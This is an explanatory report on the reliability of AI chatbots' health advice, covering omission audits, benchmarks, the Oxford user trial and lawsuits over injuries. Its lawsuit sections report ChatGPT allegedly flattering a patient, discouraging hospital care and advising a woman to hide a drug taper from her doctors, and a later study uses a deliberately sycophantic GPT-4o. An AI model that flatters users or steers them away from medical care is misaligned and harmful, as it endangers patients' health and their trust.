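A score of 59 measures how well the replies met the criteria, and OpenAI deliberately included a large share of hard cases, so the score doesn't mean that 41% of the answers were wrong. About a third of the conversations came from doctors who were trying to find the models' weaknesses. That should have put the models at a disadvantage, which makes their lead over the physicians more impressive, but only OpenAI's own clinical product had a large lead. Gemini 3.1 Pro and the physicians scored almost the same.

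### What chatbots leave out when they answer patients

In the audit by Draelos and colleagues, which is also the best source here on omissions, 18% to 22% of each chatbot's replies lacked a critical fact or piece of advice. The chatbots differed much more in how often their replies contained false or otherwise problematic content. Llama, the worst, produced such replies more than three times as often as Claude, the best.

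When asked "Why would my glands be up in my neck?", Gemini listed common causes, such as colds and ear infections, but left out cancer and autoimmune disease. Llama attributed a sudden change in bowel habits to diet, stress, travel or infection, and also left out cancer. All the causes listed were real, but someone who recognises a harmless explanation might stop there and see a doctor months later than they should have.

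Chatbots can also fail to ask for information they need. This was the most common fault in the audit, even though physicians marked it only when it made the reply problematic. All four chatbots had trouble with questions about bleeding in pregnancy, for example, because the likely causes in the first weeks are very different from those in the last three months. A doctor would first ask how far along the pregnancy was.

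These omissions differ from those in the breast cancer forum summaries, where the missing side effects may have been in posts that the model never received. Here, the reply left out cancer as a cause of swollen glands, although any of these chatbots could have listed it if someone had asked.

### Omissions in answers and summaries for doctors

Most of the severe errors that language models make on the NOHARM benchmark, which tests advice to doctors, are omissions. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) uses 100 cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Eight language models proposed suitable and unsuitable actions for each case, such as a test, a drug or a follow-up appointment, and the researchers condensed these into 4,249 options. Three physicians rated each option's suitability for the patient from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action that scores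 7 or more counts as a harm of omission, and recommending one that scores 3 or less counts as a harm of commission.

In the December 2025 version, which covered 31 models, 76.6% of severely harmful errors were omissions. The paper's abstract gives this as the share of "errors", but according to the results section it applies only to severe ones. When mild and moderate errors are included, omissions make up 50.2% of the total and are almost equally common as harmful recommendations.

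The test's design partly explains why most severe errors were omissions. If a program picked actions at random, 63.9% of its severe errors would be omissions, compared with 76.6% for the models. The automatic grader also often counted an action as missing when the reply implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told.

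The problem persists in newer models. In a 2026 revision, Wu and colleagues found potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, and omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors. Recommending nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst model was safer than no advice. In the earlier version, ten internists working without AI left out more than the average model did, and their plans scored 15.6 percentage points lower on completeness.

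Doctors who read AI summaries of patients' records have also complained more about omissions than about made-up information. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians in San Diego commented on 147 summaries written by GPT-4.

| Type of comment | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Accurate or relevant information | 71 |
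| Missing information | 46 |
| Technical limits, such as too little room for all the notes | 27 |
| Confusing information | 20 |
| Irrelevant information | 17 |
| Hallucination or error | 5 |

One summary left out that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although this was in a note given to the model. In one of the five errors, a summary called the narrowing of a heart valve moderate when the cardiologist had written "severe". One wrong word like that could do more harm than several omissions, so the counts don't show which kind of fault is more dangerous.

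The physicians' comments don't give error rates either. A physician who wanted more detail could report missing information even if the summary was adequate, and one who didn't know the patient could overlook a serious gap. The model was also the original GPT-4 from March 2023, which had room for only 8,192 tokens of notes and summary together, so some gaps will have arisen because the notes didn't fit. Kahl and colleagues cite a study of 450 clinical notes that did measure rates, and it found omissions at 3.45% and hallucinations at 1.47%. Omissions were again more common, but by a much smaller margin than in the physicians' comments.

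### Why omissions are harder to detect

Omissions are harder for patients to detect than errors, because a patient can look up a false statement. A mother who reads that most painkillers are safe during breastfeeding can check the one she takes. But if a reply about swollen glands doesn't mention cancer, a patient could look up every line, find it all correct and still not know what was missing, because noticing the omission would require the knowledge the patient was asking the chatbot for.

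Experts also find omissions hard to judge, because every reply leaves out nearly all of medicine and someone has to decide which omissions matter. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had two leading models grade the importance of particular details from medical consultations. The models' agreement was barely better than chance (kappa 0.18). A different pair of models, given written guidelines, reached 0.66.

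Even clinicians' notes are a poor standard for grading. Fox and colleagues compared 53 notes with transcripts of the consultations and found an average of 10.7 significant discrepancies per note. When minor discrepancies were included, more than half of the total were missing facts. An automatic grader that used these notes as the correct answer would often mark an omission as correct, just as one that used the gallstone thread's reference summary would have accepted "kidney stones".

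The team therefore made its own test for AI graders, published in August 2026. It listed the facts in each transcript, corrected the note until it contained them all, and then made copies with one fault each. The team removed a fact from 298 copies and added or changed one in 202. Eight versions of an AI grader scored the faulty notes and the correct ones. A grader that can detect a fault should give the faulty note a lower score, and one that guesses will do so half the time. The graders' success rates were between 0.79 and 0.94 for added or changed facts, but between 0.50 and 0.63 for omissions. When they saw one note at a time, as they would in practice, none flagged notes with omissions reliably more often than correct ones.

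Neither rewording the instructions nor combining several votes solved the problem. The grader did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The more sensitive of two such methods caught 36.9% of the faulty notes and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the good ones. The other caught 24.6% and wrongly flagged 2.7%. Both failed when the missing fact was also mentioned elsewhere in the note.

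These results are for doctors' notes, where a transcript shows what the note could have included. A patient's question to a chatbot has no transcript, so checking the answer for omissions requires a separate list of what it should include. Physicians wrote the list for HealthBench. For NOHARM, language models proposed the entries, and physicians reviewed and rated them. These lists make both tests better suited to finding omissions than an open request to look for gaps, but the tests can find only the omissions that the lists cover.

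Scores for omissions may also depend on which model does the grading. In *IatroBench* (2026), six models had average severity scores from 0.79 to 2.28 for omissions, and four of them scored below 0.5 for harmful content. GPT-5.2 scored 1.13 for omissions and 0.09 for harmful content, which suggests that a model can avoid dangerous statements and still leave out what a patient needs. But Claude Opus did the grading, and a Claude Opus model also had the lowest omission score. A grader that tends to leave out the same things as the model it is grading might not mark them as missing.

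Graders can disagree widely about answers to patients. Liu, Qiu and colleagues had three small models grade replies to simulated questions about mental health in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025). The models' agreement on whether a reply recommended home care, a medical visit or further tests averaged a kappa of 0.118. The average number of hallucinations and omissions also changed significantly with the choice of grader. Larger models would probably agree more often, but Liu and colleagues recommend using several graders and publishing how much they agree.

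Doctors may be better than AI graders at noticing omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which physicians reviewed notes with planted faults and caught omissions about as often as factual errors. Kahl and colleagues state that missing information is harder to detect than hallucinations, but their study didn't test this. Physicians know what a medical note normally contains, so they can notice a missing allergy or drug dose. Most patients don't know what a complete answer about swollen glands should include.

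## How people act on the answers: the Oxford trial and reported injuries

The audits graded chatbots' replies, but a patient's decision can be better or worse than the reply they read. A patient may ignore a bad suggestion or overlook the most important advice. To find out how often this happens, researchers have to give people a chatbot and check what they decide.

### A trial with 1,298 people

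Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this in a trial of 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. The team, led from the Oxford Internet Institute, preregistered the trial, publishing its plan beforehand so that it couldn't pick a flattering comparison afterwards.

Doctors developed ten medical scenarios for the participants to read. According to the University of Oxford, one was about a young man who gets a severe headache after a night out with friends, and another was about a new mother who is exhausted and constantly out of breath. Participants had to name a condition that might explain the symptoms and choose the right level of care, such as seeing a GP or going to A&E, the hospital emergency department.

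The researchers assigned participants at random to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a model from the company Cohere) or a control group. People in the control group could use any source they liked, such as an online search or their own judgement. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, with no person in between. Bean and colleagues report these results:

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
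| --- | --- | --- |
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |
| Control group | At least as often as people using a model | At least as often as people using a model |

People using the models named the correct condition about 60 percentage points less often than the models did when given the scenarios directly. They chose the right level of care only about 12 points less often, mostly because the models weren't very good at that themselves. People's difficulty in getting correct answers from chatbots is therefore only part of the problem. The level of care matters more for safety. A man with bleeding around the brain will still get a scan if he mistakes it for meningitis and goes to A&E, but he may die if he decides to sleep it off.

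On their website, Bean and colleagues tell readers that they are "better off using online searches" or their own judgement. They are more cautious in the paper's abstract, where they report only that people given a language model did no better than the control group.

### Where the right answer got lost

Some of the loss came from what participants told the models. Nature Asia (2026) reports that in 30 conversations the researchers read closely, participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information. The models also sometimes produced misleading or incorrect information. The University of Oxford adds that participants often didn't know what information to give a model, and that small changes in the wording of a question led to very different answers.

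A participant who reads about the new mother might type "I had a baby last month and I'm exhausted, is that normal?" A reply about broken sleep and low iron would be reasonable. But the message leaves out her breathlessness, which after a birth can come from a blood clot in the lung and needs emergency assessment. Exhaustion alone gives no particular reason to mention a clot, and the model won't receive the missing detail without a follow-up question.

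A participant who does mention it still has to judge the reply, and replies frequently mixed good and poor recommendations that people struggled to tell apart. A reply to the new mother might list tiredness, anaemia, anxiety and a clot, and suggest both resting more and going to A&E. A doctor would know which of the four to rule out first, but to everyone else they seem to carry equal weight, and the familiar ones are easier to believe.

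None of this affected the models when they worked alone, because they received every detail that the doctors had thought worth including.

Flashman (2026), in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, concludes from the trial that somebody needs to teach the public how to use these tools. The trial supports changing the chatbots at least as strongly. Doctors ask about the symptoms that matter rather than expecting patients to know which ones to mention. Failing to ask was also the most common fault in the audit by Draelos and colleagues.

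### Objections, and a study of people with real symptoms

Participants in the Oxford trial worked from written scenarios, not their own symptoms. A person with real chest pain may describe it more fully than someone who has just read about it, and may ask the chatbot more questions, so the trial could understate how much a model helps. But the scenarios also made the task easier by listing the relevant symptoms in words that doctors had chosen, whereas a patient at home has to notice that a swollen calf might be related to being out of breath.

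A bigger limitation is the age of the three models, which date from spring 2024 and were nearly two years old when the paper came out in February 2026. Newer models know more medicine, but the models' medical knowledge wasn't what held participants back when they tried to name the condition. A newer model would help more if it asked better questions, and there is now some evidence on this.

In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) studied 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app who described their symptoms to an AI system between June 2025 and April 2026. The researchers, who work at Google, built the system on the company's Gemini model and randomly assigned each person one of five versions. One behaved like an ordinary chatbot, instructed only to keep to health. Two worked through the questions that doctors learn in training, such as when the symptom began and what makes it worse.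 The other two could ask any questions but had to keep the conversation going for a minimum number of turns.

The researchers counted a version as correct if its first five diagnoses included the one the participant reported getting from a clinician. The versions with the doctors' questions were correct in 77.5% of cases and those that chose their own questions in 72.1%, a difference that chance could explain. All four versions were more accurate than the ordinary chatbot, by 27.6% on average. The underlying model was the same, so the gain came from who led the conversation.

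Clinicians also read 517 of the conversations and wrote their own lists. When only one of the two lists was right, it was the AI's about two and a half times as often as the clinicians'. The clinicians were at a disadvantage because they could not question or examine the patient. The AI's advantage came from the cases where they felt unsure, since they did about as well as the AI when they felt confident.

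These results look much better than Oxford's, but Breda and colleagues graded the AI's list, whereas Bean and colleagues graded what people concluded after reading the replies. Someone could get a correct list from SymptomAI and still pick the wrong item from it, or stay at home when they should have gone to hospital. The SymptomAI study also had no group without AI. Only 1,228 of its 13,917 participants reported a clinician's diagnosis, which the researchers could not verify.

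In a second sample of 1,509 people from a general US survey panel, accuracy was 72.6%, so the result doesn't seem to depend on who wears a Fitbit. An AI diagnosis of influenza was also strongly associated with shifts in the readings from people's wearables. This is a partial check on the diagnoses, because the association probably wouldn't have appeared if they were mostly wrong.

The study makes it plausible that a chatbot that interviews people would have done better in the Oxford trial. To confirm this, researchers would need to repeat the Oxford comparison with a 2026 model, a control group and people who are actually ill.

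### The man who replaced salt with sodium bromide

The Oxford trial used invented patients, so it couldn't show whether people were injured. The only evidence of injuries comes from individual cases, and the best documented is that of a 60-year-old man who poisoned himself with sodium bromide.

*A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a man who had read that table salt, which is sodium chloride, was bad for him and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced salt with sodium bromide for three months. He arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and doctors held him under a psychiatric order. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, compared with a normal maximum of 7.3. He spent three weeks in hospital.

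Taking too much bromide over a long period causes bromism, whose symptoms include paranoia and hallucinations. Bromism was familiar when doctors prescribed bromides as sedatives, but 404 Media's *Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT* notes that it hasn't been common for many decades. The man had bought his bromide online, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*. His doctors published the case in a medical journal in August 2025.

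His blood bromide level leaves no doubt about the cause of his illness, but ChatGPT's part in it is much less certain because the doctors never saw the conversation. They think he probably used version 3.5 or 4.0, according to *After using ChatGPT, man swaps his salt for sodium bromide*. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answers included bromide, with a remark that context matters but no specific health warning. This shows that the model could give such an answer, but not that the man received it or that he had mentioned food. The Jerusalem Post nevertheless reports as fact that ChatGPT suggested the swap to him.

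If his question gave as little context as the doctors' did, the error resembles a misaligned detail. Bromide can replace chloride in some cleaning products, so the answer would have been correct for a question about cleaning. The man's background may also have mattered, since he had studied nutrition at college and regarded the diet as an experiment on himself. Someone less confident in chemistry might have asked a pharmacist first.

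In a response quoted by The Jerusalem Post, OpenAI said that its terms rule out using ChatGPT to treat any health condition and that it has trained its systems to encourage people to seek professional guidance.

In October 2026 Illingworth put the man's question to four chatbots, along with five of the health questions people most often ask AI. None made the bromide mistake, and he found the answers good but incomplete. The result is encouraging, but this was one person's informal test. Nobody knows the man's original wording, so Illingworth could only approximate it. The case was also reported around the world, so newer models have probably been trained on many articles explaining why nobody should eat sodium bromide. Their training data may not include similar warnings about the next odd substitution someone thinks of.

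### The lawsuit over a pulmonary embolism

In the bromide case, the injury is certain but the conversation is missing. Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor from Florida, has a long record of his conversations with ChatGPT, but it is harder to establish what they caused.

CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) reports that Winters sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 22 July 2026. He had suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, in which blood clots block the arteries of the lungs, on 13 July 2025. He alleges that ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, had told him for weeks to rest in a recliner and discouraged him from getting medical help. The table is based on his lawyers' account in Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026).

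| Date | What Winters told ChatGPT | The alleged reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 October 2024 | Part of his thigh tended to go numb | Possible causes, when to seek care and advice to consult a healthcare provider |
| 8 June 2025 | Dizziness had forced him to stop in the middle of a sermon | He should "take it easy", and the symptoms would improve |
| 10 June | He was on the floor, too dizzy to walk | Instructions for getting back to the recliner |
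| June | People at church thought he was crazy not to go to hospital | He was doing something "incredibly brave" |
| About two weeks before the embolism | The dizzy spells kept coming back | He was "nowhere near" the number that leads to lasting disability |
| Hours before the embolism | His groin was tender | This was "not something dangerous" |

The first reply is roughly what a cautious doctor would want. Winters' lawyers argue that ChatGPT advised him to see a professional less often as the conversations grew longer and more personal. They allege that in June 2025 it told him he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and blood pressure, and that he was already doing 90% of what a specialist clinic would recommend. A hospital doctor later wrote, "I do not believe he has any dysautonomia".

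The reply about his groin is the most alarming if the quotation is fair. Clots in the lungs usually start in the deep veins of the legs or pelvis. New groin tenderness in a man who had hardly moved for a month was a reason to see a doctor that day.

His doctors concluded that the embolism had developed because he wasn't moving, but the complaint also contains facts that OpenAI could use in its defence. Winters stayed in the recliner largely because he felt faint when he got up, so he might have spent much of that month there even without ChatGPT's advice. Emergency staff examined him on 8 June and told him he seemed stable. His doctors also thought smaller clots might have caused the earlier dizziness. If they did, some of the clots may have formed before ChatGPT gave any advice about resting, and the main charge would be that it explained away signs of an existing illness.

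The case would then depend on whether he would otherwise have gone to hospital. Members of his church wanted him to go, and his wife is a registered nurse. The complaint quotes ChatGPT telling him, the day after the embolism, that her advice on rehabilitation "may not be safe for your unique situation". But his lawyers chose the quoted passages from more than a year of conversations, and the rest may include warnings that he ignored. He had also been frustrated with doctors since 2022, well before he used a chatbot.

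OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that ChatGPT isn't designed to replace a healthcare provider, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA* (2026). This describes the company's intention but doesn't answer the allegation that ChatGPT behaved like a provider.

### The death from epilepsy and other lawsuits

There is less public evidence in the case of Bowen Wan, an Amazon software engineer in Seattle who had epilepsy and died in February 2026. Her parents sued OpenAI and Altman in California in October. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the drug that controlled her seizures (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*) and advised her to hide the changes from her doctors (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died*). EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT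 Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports that she went from 400 milligrams of lamotrigine a day to none, and that no court has tested the claim that this contributed to her death.

Coming off an epilepsy drug can bring seizures back, and a seizure can kill, so doctors supervise it closely. The alleged advice would therefore have been dangerous for almost anyone with her condition. But some people with epilepsy die suddenly while taking their medicine as prescribed, so a death after a taper doesn't prove the taper caused it. A court would want to know how quickly she reduced the dose, when her seizures returned and whether she had decided to stop before she asked. The last point matters because a person determined to give up a drug may be safer with a gradual schedule than with none, though not if the same source tells them to hide the plan from their doctor.

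Tanatarova mentioned both lawsuits on 1 December 2026 and reported no ruling in either.

The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice* describes Winters' suit as reportedly the first to claim that a general-purpose chatbot gave harmful medical advice. Whether it is the first depends on what counts as medical, because in May the mother of a student named Samuel Nelson had already sued over his fatal overdose. She alleged that ChatGPT recommended mixing the sedative Xanax with kratom, the herbal extract that Reddit Answers had suggested for pain. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* reports that OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said the conversations took place on a version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. In another case, a man blames a mental health crisis on ChatGPT's treatment advice (CBS News' *ChatGPT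 gave a man unlicensed medical advice*, 2026).

The point about old versions matters to anyone deciding whether to use ChatGPT now, but it matters less to whether OpenAI was at fault then. Companies will be able to raise it in nearly every case, because they replace models faster than courts reach decisions.

### Why the cases don't give a rate

The handful of known injuries is compatible with very different rates of serious harm. If one in ten million of the 300 million people who ask ChatGPT about health each week were seriously harmed, that would be 30 people a week, or about 1,560 a year, and almost none of them would appear in court records or medical journals. If harm were a hundred times rarer, there would be about 16 cases a year, and the publicly known ones could be a large share of them.

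Whether a case becomes public depends on luck and persistence. The man with bromism recovered enough to explain what he had been eating. Winters survived, kept his conversations and found lawyers. Someone who dies at home after reading in a chatbot's answer that their chest pain was indigestion can't tell anyone about it, and their family may never check the chat history.

Reported cases can also overstate harm. A person who consulted a chatbot and then fell ill may blame it for an illness that would have happened anyway, and with hundreds of millions of users there will be many such coincidences. Researchers can't calculate a rate of harm from reported cases, just as they can't for a drug's side effects. They would need to follow a large group of users and compare them with similar people who didn't ask a chatbot.

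### Evidence that chatbots help

The clearest benefit of a chatbot's reply would be getting someone to seek care they needed when they would otherwise have stayed at home. Neither the Oxford trial nor the SymptomAI study could count such cases. Polls on what people do after asking a chatbot don't show how often this happens either. Many of those who saw a doctor may have been planning to go anyway, and some of those who decided against it presumably had minor illnesses, such as colds, that didn't need a doctor.

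A patient who credits a chatbot with sending them to hospital in time is the opposite case to Winters, and the story deserves the same scrutiny. The patient might have gone anyway, and the chatbot might have given the same advice to many people with nothing wrong.

Chatbots seem to send some people to a clinic, though not always for good reason. A dentist, Andrew Elnazir, told Tanatarova that patients have been arriving worried that they need a lot of work because of a chatbot's reading of a photo of their teeth. A dark spot that the chatbot takes for a cavity may be only a stain. If the dentist says so, the visit does little harm, but the patient has still paid for it and been anxious beforehand. A chatbot that sent everyone with a headache to A&E would never miss a brain haemorrhage, but it would also send many people who needed only a painkiller. Any trial of benefit would have to count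 both the emergencies caught and the unnecessary visits.

Chatbots are easier to defend for tasks that don't end in a decision to stay at home. Naheed Ali, the Miami physician who gave the earlier example of the tired patient, thinks AI is good for explaining a "high ferritin" result and for preparing questions before an appointment. A mistake in either task can still mislead the patient, but the clinician can correct it at the appointment.

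## Safeguards proposed by clinicians, patient groups and researchers

A clinician can correct a chatbot's mistake only if the patient brings it up at an appointment. Clinicians, charities and researchers have therefore proposed safeguards that act earlier, starting with the pages a model uses. They have also proposed rules for what should happen after an answer has hurt someone. Researchers have tested only a few of these ideas, and disclaimers, one of the most popular, have done poorly.

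### Better sources, and a way out for forums

One way to prevent bad answers is to control which sources the model uses. The Patient Information Forum, a British membership body, describes its quality mark for printed and digital health information, the PIF TICK, in *Health organisations raise concerns over AI-generated health information*. Organisations apply for the mark, and independent assessors decide whether they get it. In November 2026 the forum and other charities asked the government for a wider scheme of this kind, and for AI systems in the UK to prioritise the NHS and other accredited British sources. The forum's director, Sophie Randall, says answers often rely on American sources that may not apply in Britain, as happened with Google's ranges for liver tests.

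Menczer and three co-authors complain that chatbots handle questions about chest pain the same way as questions about restaurant hours. They want companies to answer health questions only from sources that professional medical societies have vetted.

One chatbot in the stem cell study almost never linked to businesses selling treatments, so companies can control which sources their chatbots cite. But good sources don't guarantee accurate answers. Xu and colleagues found that the quality of the pages Google cited had little to do with how faithfully its overviews reported them. The misleading line about double mastectomy came from a page that contained the necessary warning.

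A strict list of approved sources would also exclude most of what patients know. Medical societies are unlikely to have vetted advice on which gym machines are hard to grip with swollen wrists, and an approved page in early 2021 would not have mentioned changes to periods after a COVID-19 vaccination. A company could use vetted pages for doses, tests and treatments, and forum posts only for daily life with an illness. It would still have to classify each question, and "what helps with the pain?" could be about treatment or daily life.

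The healthcare worker who reported Reddit's AI answers about heroin wanted moderators to be able to opt their communities out, which Reddit still doesn't seem to allow. If opting out removed AI answers from a community's pages, readers would be less likely to think that the community had approved them. If it also stopped Reddit from using the community's posts in answers elsewhere, it would protect members from having their words taken out of context, but it could make those answers worse. Medical communities, some of which check clinicians' licences, are the most likely to opt out, and the system would then use posts from communities that don't check them.

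### Recording who said what

Once a system has the posts, its summary can keep the information that readers of a thread use to judge a reply. According to the human-written summary of the gallstone thread, "multiple people" had surgery to remove kidney stones. A more careful version would be "Two people who had gallstone surgery, and one who had kidney stones removed, found the operation easier than they expected." This gives the number of people and their conditions, and makes clear that they are describing their own experience.

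Researchers have tested parts of this approach. Separating experience from information, as the PerAnsSumm teams did with their five perspectives, helps readers recognise each kind of statement. But the vaccine experiments suggest that anecdotes will still influence them.

There is better evidence for counting posts. GPT-6 Luna's answers to questions about weight-loss drugs contained major errors far less often when it used a database of counted posts instead of a keyword search. A count still gives the share of posts that mention a symptom, not the risk of having it, so a summary that says "12 of 40 posts mention nausea" also needs to explain that people with nausea may be more likely to post.

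Linking each sentence in an answer to its source post is useful, but an answer can cite real posts and still give the wrong overall picture. The link should open the whole thread, not just the quoted comment, because objections to a bad suggestion are usually in the replies below it.

The writer's condition is the hardest detail to keep, because people often don't state it or state it in another post. A model that has to fill in a condition may guess, as small models did with patients' ages, so the instruction would need to allow "condition not given". Including the condition also affects the privacy of the people who wrote the posts. Someone who mentioned a rare disease in a long thread may not want a search engine to print the diagnosis beside a link to their profile.

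### Asking for missing facts

A summary can state each forum poster's condition correctly and still be useless to a reader whose own condition the system doesn't know. Draelos and colleagues found that the most common fault in chatbots' replies was failing to ask for essential information. A parent asking about constipation needs a different answer for a two-month-old than for a two-year-old, so the system should ask the child's age before suggesting water.

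The proposal that chatbots ask people more questions has some of the strongest evidence. In Google's SymptomAI study, versions that interviewed people were more accurate than an ordinary chatbot built on the same model. People also seem to want to be asked. *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) invited comments on chatbots' medical advice, and a recurring theme was that the chatbot should have asked more.

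Asking questions can also fail, because a person may not know that one calf is more swollen than the other, or may give up after the fifth question and take the first answer they find elsewhere. Each question also collects more private information. A system could start with the two most useful questions, which are probably those that could change the advice from "wait" to "go now".

### Answering the likely purpose of the question

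Wong and colleagues propose that a system work out why someone is asking, as a doctor would. A person who searches for the symptoms of a disputed disease probably believes it exists, and would want to know that most doctors don't. A person who asks why an operation is dangerous may be deciding whether to have it.

They suggest building on the Rational Speech Acts framework, a mathematical account of conversation that treats a question as an action someone chose because of their beliefs and goals. Its central step is Bayes' rule:

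P(goal | question) = P(question | goal) × P(goal) ÷ P(question)

Suppose that 60% of the people who look up hysterectomy are deciding whether to have one, and the other 40% already know the benefits and want only the risks. If 10% of the first group and 20% of the second type "why is hysterectomy dangerous", they make up 6% and 8% of all searchers. So 6 ÷ 14, or 43%, of those who type the question are still deciding. An answer that left out the benefits would fail almost half of the people who asked, even though the question sounds like a request for risks alone. The others would need only a few seconds to read an extra sentence about the benefits.

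These numbers are invented, and a company would have to estimate the real ones. Wong and colleagues suggest learning them from conversations with chatbots and from patients' exchanges with clinicians, which would raise questions about privacy.

Wong and colleagues also want the system to clarify ambiguous search terms. A search for "most common cancer millennial" returned cancers that are more frequent in that generation than in others. Most people who type this presumably want the cancers that millennials get most often, which is a different list. Wong and colleagues would also have the system explain words such as "significant" and "risk", which have different meanings in research papers and conversation, and tell readers what kind of source a fact came from, such as an advertisement or a campaign group's press release.

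They consider the view that search engines should give patients only links to trusted websites, with no AI answer. They concede that ordinary search is better than the AI tools they tested in early 2025, but argue that patients turn to AI because many don't have the time or medical knowledge to combine several difficult pages. They also argue that a system with access to a patient's records could eventually fit its answers to that patient's history. These are reasons to build a better tool, but they don't justify leaving the existing ones in place until then.

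Wong and colleagues didn't build or test such a system, but they cite an earlier experiment in which showing people recommendations that went against their preference reduced confirmation bias, the habit of favouring information that fits what one already believes. In *MedRedFlag*, GPT-5 usually went along with patients' false assumptions even when it had a list of them, which suggests that a system can identify what someone needs to be told and still leave it out of the answer. It can also misjudge the person's purpose, and a woman who has already decided on surgery may find the reassurance patronising.

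### How much technical fixes improve summaries

Some safeguards change how the model produces a summary, and researchers can measure their effect directly. So far the gains have been small.

In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) tested a knowledge graph, a database of links between things such as drugs and diseases. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarized 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and organisations that pay for care. They produced 1,800 summaries from the official trial records alone and another 1,800 with ten related research abstracts as background for each trial. A search program chose the abstracts by similarity of meaning, favouring those that the knowledge graph linked to the trial's drugs or diseases.

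Another model then estimated the probability that each sentence followed from the trial record. The average of these probabilities, called the entailment score, rose by 0.0125 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the abstracts, the three models had averaged between 0.160 and 0.251, so the improvement was about 6% or 7% from a low starting point. The share of sentences with a probability above one half rose by 1.3 percentage points. For summaries of eight sentences, that is roughly one more supported sentence in every ten summaries.

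The result is statistically significant, but with 1,800 pairs even a very small improvement can be significant. Williams also can't credit the improvement to the knowledge graph, because no group of summaries used the abstracts without it. The graph's data ended in December 2020 and covered only 56.8% of the abstracts. In an early version that relied on the graph alone, a search for pembrolizumab, a major cancer drug, returned no results.

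The study's most useful finding is that the entailment score misses unsupported claims. One annotator rated 51 of the summaries written without abstracts from 1 to 3 on six qualities. The summaries did worst on unsupported claims, averaging 1.55, although the instructions had forbidden the models to add anything to the record. The entailment score had almost no correlation with these ratings (−0.058). A developer who relied on the score could therefore report progress while the models made as many unsupported claims as before.

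Agustoslu used a prompting method called SumCoT to summarize forum threads, which raised factuality scores but lowered ROUGE and BERTScore. This trade-off may matter less to patients than to competitors. But the factuality measures can miss a misaligned detail, so a higher score doesn't show that the method would have caught the kidney stones in the gallstone thread.

### Whether disclaimers change what people do

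A disclaimer is the easiest safeguard to add, since a company can do so without changing the answer. Google has said that people using AI Overviews will be told when it is important to seek expert advice or verify what they read. In February 2026 the Guardian reported that no such warning appears when people first see medical advice. According to the Irish Examiner, which also ran the story, Google did not deny that the warning is absent at first, or that its disclaimers appear below the overview in smaller, lighter type.

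Pat Pataranutaporn, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology researcher who studies how people interact with AI, told the Guardian that disclaimers "disrupt this automatic trust" and make people read more critically. Google's disclaimer is unlikely to do that in its current position, because people who stop reading after the first lines won't see it. Moving it to the top would help only if people act differently after reading it, and researchers have found little evidence that they do.

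Denecke and Gabarron showed 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, 15 short exchanges with a chatbot about chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child's fever. Ten of the 15 answers were accurate, and seven of the 15 had a disclaimer. Depending on the exchange, between 50.4% and 88.7% of participants said they would seek a second opinion when the answer had a disclaimer, compared with a reported 40.9% to about 88% when it did not.

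The quality of the advice seems to have mattered more than whether it had a disclaimer. Among answers with a disclaimer, participants most often wanted a second opinion on one that said heartburn is never dangerous and the user should ignore it. Among answers without one, they most often wanted a second opinion on an inaccurate answer about a rash. This was probably because the advice looked wrong. Participants were less suspicious of advice that sounded ordinary. When a chatbot told someone with a headache and disturbed vision that it was probably eye strain or dehydration, 35.7% thought the answer was accurate.

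The study can't isolate the effect of a disclaimer. Everyone saw the exchanges in the same order, the disclaimers had different wording, and researchers rather than clinicians decided which answers were accurate. The 40.9% figure is also doubtful, because the other figures for answers without a disclaimer leave at least a fifth of the participants in that exchange unaccounted for.

A larger experiment did isolate the effect, though on another subject. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat whatever they had done as reasonable. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see no label, a banner stating that the chatbot was AI, a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or the same warning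 with a sentence about the harm this can do.

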